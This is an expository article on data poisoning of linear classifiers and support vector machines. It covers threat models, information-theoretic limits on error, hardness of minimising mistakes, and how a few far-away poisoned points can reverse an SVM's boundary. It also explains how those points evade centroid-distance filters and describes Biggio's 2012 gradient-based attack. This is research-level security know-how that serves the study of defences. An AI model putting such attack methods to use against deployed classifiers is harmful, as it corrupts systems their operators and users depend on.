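# Learning a classifier when a fraction of the training data is adversarial

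## What is the setting, and what counts as success?

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its operator collects messages, records whether each one is spam or legitimate, and trains the filter on them. Because spam changes, the operator keeps retraining on newer mail. Anyone can send mail to the service, and anyone with an account can report a message as spam, so some of the training data may come from people who want the filter to fail. Planting such data is called data poisoning. The question is how accurate a classifier can still be when an attacker supplies a small share of its training examples and the person training it cannot tell which ones.

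Most learning algorithms assume that their training data come from a natural, well-behaved source, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). That assumption often fails in security applications. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), vulnerable classifiers include those that keep learning from data collected during use. A spam filter is one example.

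Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The defender's sources supply n clean examples, drawn at random from the real distribution.
2. The attacker, who has seen those examples and knows how the defender will train, adds εn poisoned points and chooses both their features and their labels.
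3. The defender trains on everything together, and fresh clean examples then determine the classifier's test error, the share that it gets wrong.

The poisoning fraction ε is the number of poisoned points added divided by the number of clean points. For a training set of 4,137 clean emails, ε = 3 percent means the attacker adds 124 messages. The attacker does not tamper with the test examples. The defender may run a filter, a rule that removes unusual-looking training points, between the second and third steps.

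### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

In most of this research, the defender trains a linear classifier. Each example is a list x of d numbers, called features, such as the counts of d different words in an email. The classifier is a vector θ with one weight per feature. Its score for an example is θ·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. The classifier predicts y = +1 (say, spam) if the score is positive and y = −1 (not spam) if it is negative. The points with score zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary, which separates the two predicted classes.

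Training means choosing θ. The obvious goal is the θ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, but the number of mistakes moves in jumps. A small change in θ usually leaves it exactly where it was, so there is no slope to follow towards a better θ, and in high dimensions the search becomes very expensive. Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead. This is a convex function, bowl-shaped, so that going downhill cannot end in a false minimum. The surrogate here is the hinge loss:

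hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

A hypothetical spam filter has weight 1.2 on "prize", −0.9 on "meeting" and zero on every other word. An email that contains "prize" twice and "meeting" once scores 2 × 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.5. The loss is zero if the email is labeled spam and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 if it is labeled legitimate. A spam message that scores 0.4 is classified correctly but still has a loss of 0.6, because the loss reaches zero only at a score of 1. An email labeled legitimate that contains "prize" ten times scores 12 and has a loss of 13, although it counts as only one mistake.

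A support vector machine (SVM), in the sense used here, is the linear classifier that minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average hinge loss over the training set.

The first term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Increasing its strength λ makes the weights smaller and the classifier less able to follow individual training examples. Examples with y θ·x above 1 have zero loss and do not affect θ. The remaining examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

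Researchers still study SVMs, although neural networks have largely displaced such models in practice, partly because an SVM's loss is convex. Both sides can find the minimum of a convex loss, so the attacker can work out in advance what the defender will learn, and researchers can analyse the outcome. Questions also remain open even in the simple case. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) considers only linear models, on the ground that attacks on them remain poorly understood despite many experiments.

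### Adding, replacing and relabelling

The attacker in the game above can only add training data. Steinhardt and colleagues chose this rule because working systems constantly take in new data, such as product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, whereas an attacker would have to break in to alter existing records. Learning theorists have mostly studied other rules, under which a given percentage of adversarial data means something slightly different.

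The oldest model is malicious noise, which Valiant (1985) introduced in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* and Kearns and Li developed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it with fixed probability η; otherwise, the learner receives a clean random example. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. It cannot choose which clean examples are replaced, because chance decides that. The remaining clean examples are therefore still a random sample, so malicious noise behaves much like the addition of bad examples to a clean sample.

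"Nasty" noise removes that limit. The adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing a share η of it to overwrite, so it can delete exactly the examples that would have contradicted the poison. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this extra power matters when learners must run in polynomial time. It matters little if the learner has to work for every possible distribution of the data, because any class of rules that can be learned efficiently under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor r there are classes of rules that an efficient learner can learn with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can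 predict with even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

Those classes are artificial, but they show why the gap arises. An adversary who can only add examples must leave the original in place and visibly contradict it with a copy that carries the opposite label, while an adversary who overwrites the original leaves no trace. Blanc and colleagues show that, for learners whose output does not change when the same point is added once with each label, tolerance of malicious noise at rate η implies tolerance of nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because imitating an overwrite takes two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one. An SVM does not meet this condition, because a contradictory pair adds a hinge loss of 2 if the score lies between −1 and 1 and more if it lies outside, so the pair pulls scores towards zero instead of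 simply cancelling.

In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes labels but has no control over features. This is easier to carry out than an attack that also chooses the features, but weaker. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a version that favored the attacker, who copied examples from the test set, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. When the defender filtered the training data, this attack did far less damage than attacks that also chose the features.

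The conversion between conventions is short. Theorists usually state the corrupted share of the whole training set, η, while ε compares the poisoned points with the clean ones alone. Three points added to 100 clean ones make 3 in 103, or 2.9 percent of the total. In general

η = ε/(1 + ε) and ε = η/(1 − η).

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) uses the second expression for the number of points an additive attacker may add per clean example. If an attacker replaces 3 of 100 examples, 97 clean ones remain, so ε is 3/97, or 3.1 percent. The difference between ε and the poisoned share of the total is small here, but at ε = 30 percent, which Steinhardt and colleagues also tested, the poisoned share is 23 percent.

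### What the attacker knows and the defender does not

The attacker has the clean training data and knows the defender's algorithm, including its filter and the value of λ. Koh and colleagues also give the attacker the test set. Few real attackers would have all of this. The usual justification, which goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is that a system's security should not depend on secrecy, because a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. A defence that survives a fully informed attacker also survives a less informed one.

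A fully informed attacker may do more damage than a real one could, and Koh and colleagues measured how much more. On a spam dataset with ε = 3 percent, they compared three attacks that used the test set with versions that used only the training data. Without the test set, the test error caused by the strongest attack fell from 23.7 to 19.0 percent, and the error caused by the weakest fell from 18.3 to 10.9 percent. These errors are still large compared with the roughly 3 percent of an SVM trained on the clean data. The attacks also remained mostly effective when the defender used a different loss function or a cruder optimiser than the attacker expected, except against one filter, which discards points with high training loss.

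Blanc and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for additive corruption, an attacker who sees the particular clean sample is effectively equivalent to an "oblivious" attacker, who knows the distribution but must choose the poison before the sample is drawn. A learner that withstands the oblivious attacker can be converted into one that withstands the informed attacker by collecting a larger dataset, letting the attacker corrupt it, and training on a random subset. The attacker can then no longer tailor the poison to the exact examples that will accompany it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the result to attackers who remove points. The construction needs extra data, most of which the defender discards. The SVM experiments do not use this construction and train on all the data left after filtering, so seeing the clean sample may still help the attacker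 there.

The defender sees n(1 + ε) examples and does not know which are poisoned, or perhaps even how many. Kearns and Li give their learner only an upper bound on the error rate, since the true rate may drift over time, and they remark that most of their results do not need even the bound. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the attacker adds at most 3 percent and the defender's filter removes 5 percent of each class, which is in effect a safe guess at how much of the data is poisoned.

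The defender also has no trusted data, that is, examples known to be clean. With a large enough trusted set, the defender could train on it and ignore the rest. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small one is enough. Nobody reads the training examples one by one, so the attacker may attach labels that a human expert would reject, as long as the points pass the automatic filter.

### Overall damage and chosen victims

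*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) divides poisoning attacks into three types. An indiscriminate attack raises the overall test error, for example by making a spam filter useless for everyone. A targeted attack causes errors on particular inputs, for example to get one sender's messages into the inbox. A backdoor attack trains the classifier to mislabel any input that carries a chosen pattern, such as a bright sticker in a photograph.

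Targeted and backdoor attacks need fewer poisoned points than indiscriminate ones because they can leave most of the classifier unchanged. Koh and colleagues cite work in which about 50 poisoned points caused an error on one chosen test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to move the decision boundary for much of the distribution, so success depends on general properties of the learning method. The attacks in the following sections are indiscriminate unless stated otherwise.

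### The datasets and the yardstick

Four two-class datasets recur in the experiments. The sizes and error rates below come from Koh and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Features | Test error of an SVM trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | positive or negative review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
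| Dogfish | photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |

Steinhardt and colleagues give 5,166 features for Enron, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The features for the two text datasets are word counts, so a poisoned point can correspond to a text only if its values are non-negative whole numbers. The MNIST features are pixel brightnesses. The Dogfish features are the outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that other researchers had already trained, and the SVM takes these outputs as input instead of the pixels.

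An attack counts as strong if it raises test error by more than ε. If each poisoned point causes one mistake on a clean example, εn poisoned points cause εn mistakes, a fraction ε of the clean data. At or below this rate, halving the number of poisoned points halves the harm. A strong attack causes more than one mistake per poisoned point on average. Koh and colleagues set a higher ratio when they asked how an attacker who controls 1 percent of the training data might cause a 10 percent increase in error. Their own attack on IMDB raised test error from 12 to 29 percent at ε = 3 percent, an increase of nearly six times ε.

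Small test sets make the comparison slightly less precise. Dogfish has 600 test images, so its clean error of 1.3 percent is eight misclassified images, and a rise of 3 percentage points is eighteen more.

A real attacker may not know which filter the defender will use. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each attack against five filters separately and scored it by the smallest rise in test error among the five, so an attack that any one filter could stop scored low. Judging a defence by its worst case is harder. Holding up against every published attack doesn't show that a defence is secure, because the next attack may be better. The defender needs to know the highest test error that any choice of εn points could produce, and there are far too many choices to try them all.

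## What is the lowest error any learner could guarantee?

If a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned, a learner that must work for every data distribution cannot guarantee a test error less than ε above that of the best classifier. Given enough data, a learner could come close to this limit by choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that classifier on every dataset.

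### Two explanations for one training set

Suppose that 3 of every 100 clean messages are newsletters from one shop, and the defender does not know whether users regard them as spam. If they do, the clean data contain 3 newsletters labelled spam, and the attacker adds 3 copies labelled legitimate. If they do not, the attacker adds 3 copies labelled spam. Either way, the training set is the same 103 messages, including 3 newsletters with each label. Whichever label the learner gives newsletters, it is wrong in one of the two cases, and its test error is then 3 percent. More mail does not help, because the number of poisoned messages grows in proportion. A learner that chooses the label by tossing a coin errs on 1.5 percent of messages on average, but it still cannot guarantee an error below 3 percent with probability greater than one half.

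The same argument applies to any two clean distributions P and Q that are close enough in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of labelled examples. If P is the true distribution, the attacker adds examples that are more common under Q, and if Q is the true one, the attacker adds examples that are more common under P. The attacker can make the two mixtures identical exactly when the distance is at most ε. In the newsletter case, the distance is 3 percent.

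Clean data usually contain some errors, and the limit then applies to the error beyond that of the best classifier. Suppose 12 percent of every kind of review in a set of 10,000 film reviews carry the wrong label, so the best classifier has an error of 12 percent. One kind accounts for 395 reviews, of which about 347 are labelled positive and 47 negative. The attacker adds 300 negative copies, which makes the labels evenly split. The defender cannot distinguish this from the opposite case, in which the clean reviews of this kind were mostly negative and the attacker added positive ones. If the defender guesses wrong, it makes 300 more mistakes per 10,000 reviews, which raises the error to 15 percent.

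Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise, where the adversary supplies each example with probability η. Their learner requests positive and negative examples separately and must achieve an error below some target e on each class. The proof uses two possible rules and four examples:

| Example | Label under rule 1 | Label under rule 2 | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative | e |
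| B | positive | positive | 1 − e |
| C | negative | positive | e |
| D | negative | negative | 1 − e |

If rule 1 is true, a request for a positive example returns A with probability (1 − η)e and B with probability (1 − η)(1 − e). The adversary uses its turns, which come with probability η, to return C. If rule 2 is true, C arrives with probability (1 − η)e and the adversary returns A with probability η. The learner sees the same distribution in both cases if η = (1 − η)e, and the same trick works for negative examples. An adversary with a higher η can behave honestly some of the time to bring the rate down to this value. Any classifier then has an error of at least e on one class under one of the rules, so learning requires

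η < e/(1 + e).

For a target error of 10 percent, η must be below 9.1 percent. Equivalently, the ratio of poisoned to clean points, ε = η/(1 − η), must be below the target error e. With 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, no learner can guarantee an error below 3 percent.

The theorem covers learners that have unlimited computing time and data and can output any kind of classifier. It only requires that the possible rules include two that disagree in the way shown in the table. Linear classifiers meet this condition because two lines that cross at the origin divide the plane into four regions, one for each example. Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the noise rate is below e/(1 + e) by a margin of Δ, a learner needs on the order of e/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D is the VC dimension, a measure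 of how flexible a class of rules is. For linear classifiers through the origin, D equals the number of features.

Random errors are much less harmful than adversarial ones, because an adversary can concentrate the wrong labels on one kind of example. If each label flips at random with some probability below one half, most newsletters still carry the right label, and a learner can recover the rule from enough of them. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy under such noise, whereas in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error.

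This limit applies to the worst-case distribution, so it may not hold for a particular dataset. A defender who knows in advance that the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters may be able to rule out one of the two explanations and achieve an error below ε.

An attacker who wants a mistake on one particular input may need to change far fewer training examples than one who wants to raise overall error. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers an attacker who sees all m training examples and replaces some of them with other, correctly labelled ones. Suppose a deterministic learner has a small but not negligible chance, over the random draw of its training set, of misclassifying a given input. The attacker can make that mistake almost certain by replacing about √m examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, because almost every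 training set of size m is within about √m replacements of one that produces the mistake. For 25,000 examples, √m is about 158, or 0.6 percent of the training set. The same method can push a learner's error above a level it would usually stay below, but possibly only slightly above, so the result does not contradict a guarantee of roughly ε on average error.

### The classifier with the fewest training mistakes

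A learner that minimises training mistakes matches the lower bound, at least on the training data. Let θ̂ be the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes on the whole training set, poisoned points included, and let θ* be the one with the fewest mistakes on the n clean points. The defender cannot compute θ* without knowing which points are clean, but the proof only uses the fact that it exists.

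1. θ̂ makes no more mistakes on the clean points than on all the points together.
2. On all the points together, θ̂ makes no more mistakes than θ*, because θ̂ has the fewest.
3. On all the points together, θ* makes at most εn more mistakes than on the clean points, because there are only εn others.

So θ̂ makes at most εn more mistakes than θ* on the n clean points, which means its error on them is at most ε higher. Koh and colleagues state the same bound as η/(1 − η). If a learner only gets within k mistakes of the minimum, the bound grows by k/n, so a good approximation would be enough.

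The proof makes no assumption about the poisoned points and needs no filter. To cause the full increase of ε, the attacker has to make the learner classify every poisoned point correctly and misclassify one extra clean point for each, while θ* gets all the poisoned points wrong. The third step fails for the hinge loss because a single poisoned point can add any amount to the loss of θ*.

On IMDB, adding 3 points to the SVM's clean test error of 12 percent gives 15 percent, while Koh and colleagues reached 29 percent. On Enron, adding 3 points to the clean error gives about 6 percent, while the observed error was 24 percent.

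### From training mistakes to test error

These calculations assume that a bound on mistakes in the clean training data carries over to new examples, which it does if there are enough data. Suppose that, for every classifier the learner might choose, the error on the clean training points differs from the test error by at most Δ. Then the test error of θ̂ is at most 2Δ + ε above that of the best classifier. One Δ bounds the gap between the clean training error and the test error of θ̂, and the other bounds the same gap for the best classifier. The result holds even if the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the clean sample, because the condition covers every classifier at once.

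Kearns and Li give a version for finite classes of rules. If η is below e/4 and the sample is large enough, then with high probability any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction e/2 of the mixed sample has a true error below e. This is because a rule with a true error of e or more disagrees with each example with probability at least 3e/4, so it is unlikely to disagree with only e/2 of a large sample. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, because this has to hold for all such rules at once. The proof is simple, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of about four. With 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, it guarantees an error just under 12 percent instead of 3 percent.

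IMDB has 89,527 features and only 25,000 clean training examples, which is too little data for an argument of this kind over all linear classifiers. If no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear classifier can fit any set of labels, including those of the poisoned points, so the smallest number of training mistakes is zero. The three-line proof still holds, but it puts no useful limit on test error, since a classifier can fit every training label and do badly on new reviews. Enron and Dogfish also have more features than clean examples. Of the four datasets, only MNIST-1-7 has many more examples than features.

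The SVM trained on clean IMDB data still reaches 12 percent test error because its penalty on large weights excludes most of the classifiers that fit the training labels by accident. A learner that counts mistakes would need a similar restriction. It could limit the size of θ and count an example as a mistake whenever y θ·x is below 1, which includes examples it classifies correctly but only narrowly. The three-line proof still holds, since each point still counts as 0 or 1, and standard learning theory can then bound Δ using the size of the weights and feature vectors instead of the number of features. But the starting error would be higher than 12 percent, because some correctly classified reviews would now count as mistakes. So 15 percent is a reasonable target for IMDB, but there is no proof that a learner can reach it.

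### Why defenders do not use this rule

Minimising mistakes is easy for some kinds of rule, such as the symmetric functions that Kearns and Li discuss, where the label depends only on how many yes-or-no features are on. The learner groups the examples by that number and gives each group its majority label. This minimises mistakes exactly, runs quickly, and tolerates malicious noise at a rate within a constant factor of the limit. Linear classifiers cannot be fitted one group at a time like this, because changing one weight affects every example that has the feature.

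If some linear classifier makes no mistakes, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds one efficiently. If none is perfect, the best known efficient algorithms are guaranteed to beat guessing only when the best linear classifier errs on at most about log(d)/d of the examples, where d is the number of features, according to Daniely (2015) in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*. For IMDB, that is roughly 0.01 percent, or about three reviews in the training set.

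There is also evidence that much better algorithms do not exist. Koh and colleagues cite 2009 papers by Feldman and colleagues and by Guruswami and Raghavendra, which show that even approximate minimisation is hard. According to Daniely, Feldman and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always distinguish datasets on which some linear classifier makes almost no mistakes from datasets on which every linear classifier does barely better than guessing. This rules out an efficient method for finding even a mediocre classifier whenever a very good one exists, because such a method would succeed on the first kind of dataset and fail on the second, and so tell them apart.

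The proof assumes that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat longer than polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The result also applies only to learners that must output a linear classifier. A defender who only cares about accuracy could use another kind of classifier that is easier to find.

Daniely closes this gap with a stronger assumption about puzzles in which each unknown is +1 or −1 and each constraint fixes the product of K unknowns, some with their signs reversed. In a large random puzzle, no assignment satisfies many more than half of the constraints. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random puzzles from puzzles in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, if the number of constraints is not too large. He then converts each puzzle into a set of labelled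 examples. Some linear classifier gets almost all the labels right if the puzzle is nearly solvable, but no classifier can predict the labels from a random puzzle. An efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing on examples from nearly solvable puzzles could therefore distinguish them from random puzzles, which would contradict the assumption.

Therefore, for any constant error rate, however small, there are distributions on which some linear classifier achieves that rate but no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50 percent. This holds even if every feature is +1 or −1 and that classifier gets nearly all examples right by a margin.

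How much weight this deserves depends on the assumption about puzzles. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, ordinary elimination of unknowns finds it, so the hardness comes entirely from the few violated constraints. Several large families of algorithms provably fail on this noisy version. But Daniely and two colleagues had earlier based hardness results on a broader, more speculative assumption, which other researchers refuted about a year later. One of Daniely's results needs no assumption. It applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, which include versions of most known learning methods. It shows that these algorithms cannot do better than guessing when the best error rate shrinks slowly as the number of features grows.

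All these theorems are worst-case results. They show that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every distribution, and the distributions on which algorithms fail come from specially constructed puzzles. In the poisoning game, the attacker designs only the εn added points, while the clean emails or reviews come from ordinary users who are not trying to encode a hard problem. Koh and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that the hardness results do not apply in practice. Some well-behaved distributions are known to be easier. If the feature vectors are uniformly distributed, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best error as desired. Reaching the best error exactly may still be infeasible, since Daniely cites a proof, under another unproven assumption, that learning the best linear classifier exactly is hard when the features are normally distributed.

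A wide gap between the classes also helps, to a limited extent. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* assumes that every clean point lies at least a distance γ from the correct boundary, on a scale where the points have length at most 1. Earlier efficient algorithms reached error e only if the noise rate was at most proportional to eγ. The paper's algorithm, which does not minimise a convex loss, tolerates a noise rate proportional to eγ√log(1/γ). The additional factor is about 2 at γ = 0.01. The limit of Kearns and Li, however, does not shrink as γ does. Stronger assumptions about the clean data allow efficient algorithms to come closer to that limit.

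### Limiting the loss of each point

A defender who cannot minimise mistakes directly might look for a loss that is easier to handle but still limits the influence of each point. Koh and colleagues suggest bounded, non-convex losses, although they did not test any. A simple example is the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss cut off at 1:

ramp loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y θ·x)).

Every misclassified point has a ramp loss of exactly 1, however far it lies on the wrong side, so the email in the earlier example with a hinge loss of 13 has a ramp loss of 1. The three-line proof also works for the ramp loss, so the classifier that minimises it has an average ramp loss on the clean points at most ε above the lowest possible. The fraction of clean points it misclassifies is no higher than that average.

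The disadvantage is that a learner that reduces the ramp loss in small steps may not reach the minimum. Consider a classifier with a single weight θ, trained on 100 clean points with feature 1 and label +1, and 3 poisoned points with feature 50 and label −1. Any θ of 1 or more classifies all the clean points correctly and has a total ramp loss of 3, the lowest possible. At θ = −0.02, the classifier gets every clean point wrong and every poisoned point right, for a total loss of 100. Increasing θ from there to zero raises the total to 103, because the poisoned points start to incur a loss while the clean ones are still at their maximum. The total falls only once θ is above zero, so a learner at −0.02 that takes only small, loss-reducing steps stays there.

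Without a penalty on the weight, the hinge loss for these 103 points is lowest at θ = −0.02. A defender who makes the obvious choice of training an SVM first and then switching to the ramp loss therefore starts at the bad local minimum. A filter would easily catch a feature of 50 among features of 1, but the example shows how an attacker could exploit a bounded loss. Koh and colleagues warn that an attacker could aim for a bad local minimum instead of a large loss.

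Trying many starting points may help on a given dataset, but if the assumption behind Daniely's theorem holds, no efficient algorithm can always minimize the ramp loss. On the theorem's hard distributions, some classifier gets nearly all examples right with y θ·x above 1, so its average ramp loss is close to zero. An efficient algorithm that always found the minimum would find a classifier at least that good, which the theorem rules out. A bounded loss therefore gives the defender a guarantee about the best classifier, but no guarantee of finding it. The defender can always minimize the hinge loss, though a few points may have moved its minimum.

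## How can a few points change a support vector machine so much?

A training example can affect an SVM's weights more the further it lies from the origin, and the hinge loss doesn't limit this effect. Three poisoned points can outweigh 100 clean ones if they are far enough from the origin and all push the weights in the same direction.

### The balance of pulls

At the minimum of the training loss, the pulls of all the training points and of the regulariser cancel. For an SVM trained on n clean and εn poisoned points, this stationarity condition is

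(1 + ε)λθ = (1/n) Σ_clean a y x + (1/n) Σ_poisoned a y x.

The factor a is 1 for a point with y θ·x below 1, where the loss is positive, and 0 for a point with y θ·x above 1. At exactly 1, where the hinge loss has its corner, a can take any value from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + ε comes from averaging the loss over n(1 + ε) points.

The left side is the regulariser's pull on θ towards zero, which grows with the weights. The first term on the right is the combined pull of the clean points. Each clean point with a positive loss pulls θ in the direction y x, which improves the fit to that point. The second term is the pull of the poisoned points.

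A misfitted point pulls with a strength equal to the length of x, its distance from the origin. In the earlier spam example, a message labelled legitimate that contains "prize" ten times pulls the weight of "prize" down ten times as hard as one that contains it once. The strength does not depend on how wrong the classifier is, so the message pulls equally hard at a score of 12 and at a score of 0, and stops when the score falls to −1.

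If the longest poisoned feature vector has length R, the poisoned term can be as large as εR. Leverage here means that an attacker with few points can compensate by placing them far from the origin.

The loss is convex, so any θ that satisfies the condition is a minimum. The attacker can therefore choose a bad θ first and then look for poisoned points that make it satisfy the condition, as Koh and colleagues do in one of their attacks.

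### One useful feature

Suppose the first feature of every clean point equals its label, +1 or −1, and the other d − 1 features are standard normal noise. The attacker adds 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, all with first feature −r, other features 0 and label +1. The defender uses no regularisation and has so much data that the noise averages out.

The SVM then gives the noise features zero weight. A non-zero weight on noise would raise y θ·x for some clean points and lower it equally for others, and because the hinge loss is convex, this can only increase the average loss. It would make no difference to the poisoned points, which have no noise. That leaves the first weight, w. The total loss per clean point is

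max(0, 1 − w) + 0.03 max(0, 1 + rw).

Between w = −1/r and w = 1, both terms are positive and the slope is −1 + 0.03r. The clean points contribute the −1, which pushes w up, and the poisoned points contribute the 0.03r, which pushes it down.

If r is below 33.3, the slope is negative and the loss is lowest at w = 1, where the clean points have zero loss. The classifier gets every poisoned point wrong and every clean point right, so its test error is 0. If r is above 33.3, the slope is positive and the loss is lowest at w = −1/r, where the poisoned points have zero loss. Because this weight is negative, the classifier gets every clean point wrong and its test error is 100 percent.

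| r | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = −1/r | Trained weight | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1 | 0% |
| 30 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1 | 0% |
| 40 | 1.23 | 1.03 | −0.025 | 100% |
| 70 | 2.13 | 1.01 | −0.014 | 100% |

At r = 40, the classifier with w = 1 makes 3 mistakes per 100 clean points, all on poisoned points and each with a loss of 41, for a total of 123. The classifier with w = −0.025 gets all 100 clean points wrong, but each mistake has a loss of 1.025, for a total of 102.5. The hinge loss is therefore lower for the classifier that is always wrong on clean data. The earlier example with 103 points, where the hinge loss was lowest at w = −0.02, is the same calculation with r = 50.

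### More features give the attacker more room

A value of −34 is easy to spot among values of +1 and −1. But many filters measure only how far a point lies from its class centroid, which is the average of the points in its class. With enough noise features, the clean points are just as far away.

The centroid of the positive class is at 1 in the first feature and 0 in all the others. A clean positive point differs from it only in its d − 1 noise features. Each contributes about 1 to the squared distance, so the point lies about √(d − 1) from the centroid. The poisoned point lies r + 1 away. A filter with radius √(d − 1) therefore lets the attacker use

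r = √(d − 1) − 1,

which exceeds 33.3 once d is above about 1,180. With 5,000 features, r can be almost 70, and the attacker needs only 1.4 poisoned points per 100 clean ones to reverse the classifier.

This filter removes about half of the clean data, more than most defenders would want. A radius that keeps 95 percent of the clean points is larger by about 1.2, and the attack then works when there are about 1,100 features or more.

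The extra features do not increase the clean points' pull in the same way. A clean point is about √d from the origin, but most of that length is noise in a random direction. Over many points the noise averages to zero, leaving an average pull of 1 along the first feature. The poisoned points have no noise, and their whole length lies along the first feature, so their pulls add up.

The example is simplified. The jump from 0 to 100 percent happens because every clean point has exactly the same value of y times the first feature. In real data these values vary and many features carry some information, so an attack usually reverses only some of the predictions. The attacker may also face limits on the features, since the count of a word in an email cannot be −34. With a finite sample, the noise does not average out exactly, and an SVM with more features than training points could use that noise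 to memorise the labels.

The filter in the example also uses the true centroids, whereas a real defender has to estimate them from the poisoned data. If the two classes are the same size, poisoned points at r = 34 move the first feature of the estimated positive centroid from 1 to about −0.98, which brings the centroid closer to them. But a filter that measures distance along the line between the two centroids would remove these points, because the noise features do not affect that distance.

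### Any boundary, but not any weights

In the worked example, the attacker completely reverses the decision boundary. If feature values have no limit and the training data isn't filtered, the attacker can produce any other boundary, even by poisoning a tiny fraction of the data.

Let m be the average of y x over the clean points, and let θ be a weight vector with the boundary the attacker wants. Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change the boundary, so the attacker can make θ so small that every point, clean or poisoned, has y θ·x below 1. Every point then pulls at full strength, and the stationarity condition becomes

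(1 + ε)λθ = m + εz,

where z is the value of y x shared by all the poisoned points. The attacker solves this for z. With any regularisation at all, the SVM has only one minimum, so it learns exactly this θ. Since θ is tiny, z is close to −m/ε. The poisoned points have to lie about ‖m‖/ε from the origin, which in the worked example is 1/0.03, or 33.3. A single poisoned point among n clean ones has to lie about n‖m‖ away.

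Steinhardt and colleagues warn that a single poisoned point can sometimes change the model arbitrarily. That is true of the boundary, but the attacker cannot freely choose the size of the weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much poison an attacker needs to produce a given weight vector when the features are unlimited. Their result covers several losses, and for the hinge loss without regularisation a short argument gives the answer:

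1. The pulls have to cancel, so the sum of a y θ·x over all the points, clean and poisoned, must be zero.
2. A poisoned point can contribute at most 1 to that sum, because it stops pulling when y θ·x rises above 1.
3. If the clean points contribute −P each on average, the attacker needs a poisoning fraction of at least P.

In the worked example, a target weight of −1 gives P = 1, so the attacker would need as many poisoned points as clean ones. With a target of −0.03, the attacker needs only 3 percent as many poisoned points as clean ones. Both weights give the same wrong predictions, so aiming for −0.03 doesn't make the attack less effective.

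Lu and colleagues tested their threshold with logistic regression, another linear method, on a small dataset with two features. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero when ε was at or above the threshold for the target weights, but not when it was below. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Because it penalises the squared error, a point's influence on the weights grows with its error as well as its distance, so any share of poisoned data can produce any target weights.

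Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, found a similar difference between weights and boundaries when there are no clean data. To make an SVM learn a particular weight vector θ, a teacher needs λ‖θ‖² examples, rounded up, where λ weights the penalty against the sum of the losses instead of their average. With λ = 1 and a θ of length 3, that is nine examples. To teach only the decision boundary, one example is enough for any λ, because the teacher can aim for a shorter weight vector.

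### The first attack on support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues published the first poisoning attack on SVMs in 2012. They wrote that earlier work on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detection methods.

The attacker starts with a clean point from one class, flips its label and adds it to the training data. The attacker then moves the point in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set. After every step, the attacker retrains the SVM and recomputes the direction. The attack ends when a further step barely increases the loss.

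To find the direction, the attacker has to predict how the trained SVM will change when the poisoned point moves slightly. Biggio and colleagues derived this prediction from the stationarity condition. If the movement is small enough, the training points at exactly y θ·x = 1 stay there and no other point crosses that value, which gives a set of linear equations for the change in the weights. The prediction fails if a point does cross, so the steps have to be small. The poisoned point must also start with a positive loss. If it moves to where y θ·x is above 1, it no longer affects the weights, and the attack stops making progress.

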